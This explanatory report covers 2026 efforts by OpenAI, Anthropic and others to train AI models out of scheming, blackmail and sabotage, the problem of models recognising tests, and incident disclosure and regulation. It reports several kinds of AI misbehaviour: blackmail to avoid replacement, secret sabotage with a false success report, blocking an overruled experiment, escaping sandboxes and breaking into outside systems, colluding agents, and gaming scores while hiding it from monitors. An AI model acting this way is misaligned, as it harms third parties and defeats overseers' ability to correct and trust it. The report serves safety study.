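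Searches of a model's internals can't yet establish that a fix removed the fault. A search that finds nothing has the same weakness as a relearning test that doesn't recover the knowledge, because the knowledge may be stored in a form the search doesn't detect. Ruling that out would require understanding everything the weights do. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, can read stored knowledge directly from the weights of two-layer networks and so check whether unlearning erased a concept or only stopped it from showing, but they describe large models as "far from interpretable".

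## Training models not to deceive or blackmail when they can recognise a test

Researchers can't yet confirm a repair by looking inside a model, so companies mostly judge training fixes by testing how the model behaves. Such a test is informative only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Recent models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and some behave better when they notice they are being tested. This is a particular problem for deception and blackmail, because companies have to test for them with invented situations, which a capable model may recognise as fake.

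OpenAI and Anthropic have each described in detail how they trained models out of such behaviour.

### Written rules against deception

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, to prevent scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Nobody can observe a model's aims directly, so they counted "covert actions", which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They found behaviour of this kind in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

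OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes some of the tests. In one, the model has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit, and researchers check whether it falsifies the log. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished. A third is a quiz in which the model learns that a high score will have a bad consequence, such as losing some of its abilities.

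The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to treat doubtful cases as violations. If it can't follow the rules, it must refuse the task and say so openly. OpenAI hoped a model reasoning from general principles would apply them in situations it had never encountered.

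The researchers tested this with 26 evaluations containing more than 180 situations. Different people built the evaluations by different methods so that they would not resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. OpenAI says the remaining failures were rare but serious.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a typical deception is claiming to have fixed a user's code. The training cut deception in these conversations by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two results differently, and it does not fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that the models had recognised the invented situations as tests.

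### How test recognition can lower a score

Both models write out their reasoning before they act, so the researchers could edit it and see what the models did next. Removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. The models were therefore behaving well partly because they recognised a test.

The training had also made the models recognise tests more often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model never deceives when it suspects a test and deceives 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 35% of cases, its measured rate of deception is 13%. If training makes it suspect a test in 98% of cases, the measured rate drops to 0.4%, the same fall as o3's, but the model is still just as deceptive in real use. A rise to 98% would be extreme, and OpenAI suggests only that recognition could explain some of the reduction.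 The score alone isn't enough to tell how much.

Models also learn to recognise tests without any safety training. OpenAI later found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during the part of its training that aimed only to make it more capable. That training included none of these tests. OpenAI thinks that reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, which it calls metagaming, may simply help models get high scores.

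In the log test, the released version of o3, which had also been through safety training, misbehaved in 0.7% of runs, down from 95.2% late in the capability training. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. In the quiz, misbehaviour rose over the same period, from 1.7% to 10.8%.

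### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described a test in which the model could read a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic reports in *Agentic Misalignment*, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Opus 4 would often threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

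In June 2025 Anthropic extended the experiment to 16 leading models from several developers. According to *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the fictional companies gave the models only harmless business goals and let them send emails without approval. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that some models used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

In May 2026, Anthropic published its account of the repair, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first looked for the cause, and concluded that it was mainly a gap in the safety training rather than earlier training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Almost all of the safety training consisted of chats, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. In this unfamiliar setting, Claude seemed to treat the emails as the start of a dramatic story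 and to act as an AI in science fiction might. In a similar scenario, it misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### Near copies of the test

The obvious fix was to train on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. Showing the AI resisting was not enough, and responses that also explained the ethical reasons worked far better. Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked just as well with much less data.

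| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, AI resists and explains why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

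The last two rows have the same score, but the two kinds of training had different results in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran, which covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near copies did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best of all those they compared. In the advice conversations, the user faces the temptation and Claude only discusses it, so the model never practises passing a test like the blackmail one. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave.

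Another experiment used even less similar material, consisting of documents about the constitution along with fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but the combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further trial, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near copies of the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. Anthropic had trained two released models this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5.

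A shorter public version of the account, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The first of these models was trained on near copies of the test and later ones had the broader training, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two repairs apart.

Anthropic finished pretraining the models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. This is an important protection against test recognition. Experiments on newer models may well lack it, since the press covered the scenario widely.

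Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm on its own initiative, and they describe Opus 4.5's 0% as a result on their current tests, not a guarantee. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, so the methods may work less well as models become more capable. They also don't believe this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

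### Other failures in later models

A good way to test such a fix is to look for related failures that its designers did not have in mind. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind on models from six companies. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, but its managers overrule it and say the decision is final.

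Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted this only when a manager asked detailed questions. The Claude models told the team about any interference, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

All three Claude models came after Haiku 4.5, so they had perfect scores on the blackmail test. Open disobedience is much less alarming than blackmail, because the managers can respond to it. Still, the repair had not taught the models to accept a decision they disagreed with. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and developed the scenario mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against ranking models by these rates.

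In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better.

### Measuring recognition inside a model

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 13% of the time in one set of tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. This count misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

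Researchers can also look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports finding one in all six openly available models it examines. Its detectors scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As with hidden triggers, the pattern may be present without affecting the model's behaviour.

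To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the model's ability to recognise it. In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified patterns of activity associated with ideas like "fake or suspicious content". These patterns had grown stronger during training, and the blackmail emails activated them. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so Anthropic concluded that recognition accounted for only part of the improvement.

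Anthropic also estimated how often Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, recognised a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model showed internal signs of considering whether it was being tested. It showed such signs without mentioning a suspicion in 6.5% of individual turns, and voiced a suspicion in only 1.1%. A company that relied on what the model wrote would have missed most of the recognition that Anthropic detected.

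### What recent system cards report

Companies publish a safety document called a system card with each major model, and several from 2026 report that models behaved better but also recognised tests more often. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment but mentioned that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests and reasons about grading at significant rates, and that this is "not always verbalized".

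The pattern continued in November with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

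OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test from similar exercises in which the model could also get the answer by attacking a system it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it had not trained Astra on traps built to resemble this test, though it had penalised cheating on other tasks.

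*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation is contrived and that, in at least half the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI says most of that reasoning was about whether the exercise had deliberately been made impossible. Sol also discussed how the trap might have been built but still attacked in more than half the runs, so suspicion alone can't explain Astra's clean score.

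Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at its highest reasoning-effort setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of that rate and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

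Recognising a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra into simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be harmed, these results would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. The institute was still investigating.

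OpenAI also tried to make a test that looks like ordinary work. It took 54,218 real programming tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both models continue from there. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks in which neither model voiced such recognition, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the trap, although unspoken recognition could still have contributed.

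### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI could develop training fixes. They had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, in small models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Claude read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated this for up to two days.

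The researchers took unusual care to find out whether the fixes generalised:

- Each method had to improve three to five different tests at once. If any one of them failed to improve, the overall score was zero.
- A further test remained hidden from the AI researchers. The top-scoring method beat the original model on it for all ten failures.
- An AI auditor then held open-ended conversations with the repaired models. They did better than the originals on almost every failure and length of conversation.
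- The researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains held up.

The conversations with the auditor are the most independent of these checks, because Chen and colleagues had already used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods. They also found that training against a single test did not generalise, which agrees with Anthropic's experience with near copies of the blackmail scenario.

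The AI systems doing the research sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a test's format and tried to hide this from the monitoring program. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

These experiments show that careful training can reduce several known failures without just fitting the model to the test. They provide less evidence about test recognition in the largest models, because recognition seems to increase with a model's size. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models go through. In a separate trial on an early version of Opus 4.8, they rejected any fix that increased test recognition, a rule that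 companies could easily adopt.

### Removal or better concealment

OpenAI acknowledges that training against scheming may only teach a model to hide it better. The sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained kept their planted behaviour through safety training.

Improvement across many different situations is good evidence against the simplest kind of false repair, in which a model learns the right response to one familiar scenario. Such a model should do little better than before in 180 situations built by other people. The results of Anthropic's advice training are even harder to explain this way, because the training contained no scenarios like the test.

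But even unusual tests are staged, so a model that had learned to behave well whenever a situation seemed staged would pass them all, and adding more tests would not expose it. This explanation for good results is less likely for Anthropic's later models than for Sonnet 4.5, because training on advice gives a model little practice at spotting traps. It remains possible, because o3 became better at recognising tests during training that had nothing to do with safety.

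The most useful evidence therefore comes from measuring how models behave when they are made less able to recognise a test. Recognition accounted for only part of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5, and results on the tasks from OpenAI's staff also suggest a real improvement in Astra. These companies have probably made deception and blackmail rarer, though by less than the test scores suggest. None of the evidence shows that they have removed the underlying tendencies.

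The experiments depend on detecting when a model recognises a test, and this is becoming harder. Astra includes incriminating information in its written reasoning less often than Sol does, and has more control over that reasoning. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in reasoning of moderate length, and Sol 16.1%. Transformer reports that OpenAI admitted it would probably not catch Astra deliberately underperforming.

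Recognising a test can distort a model's score even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspects that noticing a test simply reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. That would be much less sinister than deliberate concealment, but the model would still behave worse in ordinary use, where it is seldom reminded of them. When OpenAI examined samples of real traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or monitoring in only about 0.01% of programming conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

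## How companies report fixes and who checks them

Outsiders can read the test results for GPT-6 Astra and the recent Claude models only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish them. By contrast, when makers of cars and medical devices repair a dangerous product, the law requires them to report or record specific information, and a regulator can ask questions afterwards. AI companies now also have legal duties after a serious incident, but these mostly concern the incident itself rather than the fix.

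| Rules | What the company must report or record about the repair | Must it check that the repair worked? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US vehicle recalls | The remedy, and how many vehicles have received it | No, but the regulator can investigate later |
| US medical devices | The cause, the action taken and the results | Yes, and also that it did no new harm |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | No |
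| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The root cause, and measures taken or planned | Not expressly |

### Cars and medical devices

An American car maker has five working days to tell NHTSA once it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. Its report, like the one Waymo filed over school buses, covers the cause, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. NHTSA publishes the report, so anyone can compare it with what the cars do afterwards. But the company doesn't have to include any tests of the remedy, and its later quarterly reports give only the number of vehicles that have received it. If a recall query shows that the remedy was inadequate, NHTSA can order the company to do more.

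Medical device makers have to check their own fixes. Until 2 February 2026, the FDA's rules required a company to verify or validate a corrective action to ensure that it was effective and did not adversely affect the finished device. The FDA then replaced most of those rules with an international standard, ISO 13485, which keeps both duties. The company must determine the cause of the problem, act on it, verify that the action does not harm the device's safety, performance or legal compliance, and review whether the action was effective. Under either set of rules, AECL would have needed more than a calculation to support its claims about the Therac-25's switches.

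The evidence usually stays in the company's files, which are open to FDA inspectors but not to the public. The new rule lets inspectors see more, including internal audits that the old rule exempted. During a recall, the FDA expects "effectiveness checks", which only establish that customers received the notice and acted on it.

### What AI laws require after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to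 mention a fix.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds require that serious harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly see anonymised yearly summaries.

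Another part of SB 53 comes closer to regulating announcements of fixes. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from a company's models or about how the company manages those risks, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a company that sincerely announced a fix that didn't work would probably not be penalized.

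The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, the report has to cover the chain of events, the root cause, any safeguards that failed, and what the company has done or intends to do. The first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

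The code does not specify what evidence would show that an incident is resolved. However, if an incident seriously undermines a company's earlier argument that a model's risks are acceptable, the company has to update that argument. This is the closest any of these AI rules comes to requiring proof of a fix.

It is harder to tell whether the two laws cover incidents inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company intends to comply with them, applies its risk process to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get around human oversight. The most serious incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

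### Investigating the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored.

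OpenAI described its first repairs on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put stronger barriers between its models and the internet, designed so that breaking through one would not be enough to get online. It had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI did not say the problem was fixed. It had "defined and started implementing" the new security requirements, and a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to meet them.

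Eight days later, three outsiders published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They did the work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. They estimate they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

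Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but they were investigating the failure, not OpenAI's planned repairs. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. They did not see OpenAI's separate report before it was published and did not confirm its claims. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This training might explain why the agents followed one another's instructions, but it was also outside the investigation's scope.

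OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The removed details matter more for judging a fix, because training is an obvious place to look for the cause of the problem.

The investigators also had too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000 for the work. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected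 some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. Stronger barriers only suppress the failure, since the agents may still try to get out. OpenAI seems to have agreed, because its August plan also included more training against cheating, deception and unauthorised access.

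### The second pause

On 20 September, soon after the new safeguards were in place, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help. OpenAI explained the failure by referring to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In that safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

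The first assumption was false and the second was true. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The training run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If OpenAI's August rule applied to this alert, as it apparently should have, they stopped the run about two hours late.

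OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It promised not to resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had tried harder to break its own defences. It also gave up training the model involved, although it said that "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". This penalty had therefore not been enough to prevent the behaviour.

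After July, OpenAI cut down the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. To test the repairs, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services". OpenAI had closed the route used in July and left others open, much as Microsoft did with Internet Explorer, but it found many of these openings itself and published the embarrassing result.

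OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. In its statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This carefully limited claim does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or one that would set off an alarm. The claim is reasonable if the alarms work and somebody acts on them in time.

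OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is the fullest account of what changed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to get out, and each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The rule against internet access is much broader than a fix for one vulnerability. But it is still an aim, and OpenAI has to keep checking that it is met, because the model that got out in September was not supposed to have internet access either.

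OpenAI also addressed the September delay by building a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control doesn't rely on each job to shut itself down, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The extra circuit in the Therac-25 was similarly independent of the software. A person or program still has to give the order, and in September, deciding whether to stop the run probably took longer than stopping it.

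OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had designed this system with the July incident in mind, so the real alert in September is better evidence that the monitoring works.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's internal reviews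 may go to its own safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says it is still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

### Reporting failures before fixing them

Until September, OpenAI had no fixed rule about which incidents to make public. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says the company acknowledged some of them only after other people had reported them. OpenAI knew that its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring, but it didn't regard this as a security incident and chose not to disclose it.

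On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure procedure and six new incident reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected case. Cases ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Larger investigations, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

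The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI may publish a report before it has investigated or fixed the behaviour. This is better than announcing a failure and its fix together, because outsiders can look for the failure themselves and later check whether it has gone. But the reports don't show how often incidents happen. OpenAI warned against using them to judge frequency, and described the first six as neither a complete list nor a full picture of how severe its incidents had been. A fall in the number of reports would therefore be poor evidence of a fix.

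No common standard requires other companies to follow the same procedure. OpenAI said it hoped to develop one with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic began searching its own records after the Hugging Face attack became public. It reported that it started the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day because some transcripts suggested that Claude had reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

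That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that it should have included. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for outside review had therefore helped to expose this incident before METR reviewed any of those transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

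When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's known incidents did not directly contradict this, because they happened in tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. But the safeguards around its tests were clearly inadequate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

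In October Anthropic published a broader report on unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of demonstrating how to use web pages. It found a police page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and submitted it. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not expressly mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

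Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that the incidents had limited impact and that none involved customer data or the company's internal systems. Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls were effective. This condition is sensible and similar to the one for medical devices, but Anthropic itself will decide when it has been met. By November, the company was saying that it had temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access and was monitoring the remaining web-search tests in real time.

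Another Claude incident occurred in July, when the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day in October.

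Anthropic restarted the exercise many times from one point in the record. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began an attack on a real software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Anthropic presented this as an investigation of a failure, but the figure would also be a useful baseline for judging a fix. If a later version attacked in 5% of replays from the same point, outsiders would at least know how much had changed in that situation. They would also need to try new situations, as with the blackmail test.

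### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, widespread, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR reviewed two parts of the report. The terms of the two reviews differed from each other and from those of METR's work at OpenAI.

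| METR's subject | What METR could see | What the company could do to METR's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's July incident (published in August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and staff | Remove non-public information, except the scope and terms |
| Misalignment at Anthropic (October) | Only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Remove anything, or veto publication |
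| AI's role in Anthropic's own research (November) | The internal report, extensive other data, and staff | Remove non-public information, but METR could disclose this |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk had been low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

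Anthropic removed nothing from Jurkovic and colleagues' review, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. But they relied on what Anthropic had written and did not check the underlying data. Some of the examples they read were missing from the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access for the November review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended heavily on the removed material. Anthropic did make redactions, which limited how precisely METR could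 describe the speed-up in the company's research, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it access and computing credits. It has no legal power to demand evidence, and a company that dislikes its conclusions can decline to invite it again. By contrast, the FDA could order AECL to repeat a test, and NHTSA can require Waymo to hand over its data.

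### The return of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's newest models and told the US government. On 12 June 2026, the government imposed export controls so broad that Anthropic had to take the models offline.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency examined the changes and said they were not good enough. Anthropic made more fixes, the heads of the agencies involved gradually approved them, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

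If the official's account is right, outside testers rejected a company's claimed fix and got a better one within three weeks. Few other repairs to AI systems in 2026 faced a comparable check. But the account comes mainly from one unnamed person on the government's side, and it doesn't include test results or any standard that the second set of fixes had to meet, so outsiders don't know why the agencies were satisfied.

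The solution also limited who could use the models. The government cleared Fable 5 for wide release, but Kumari reports that Mythos 5 returned only for approved US organisations. Cybersecurity experts had written to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, so fixing only Anthropic's models would have left attackers with others to use.

The approval concerned what people could get the models to do and didn't cover what Mythos 5 might do without being asked. The UK institute's incident happened the same month the model returned.

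### Results from before and after a fix

A single test score after a repair gives little information about the repair. If a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests, the safeguard may have lowered the rate from 80% or from 11%. The model may also lack the knowledge to be dangerous even when it complies.

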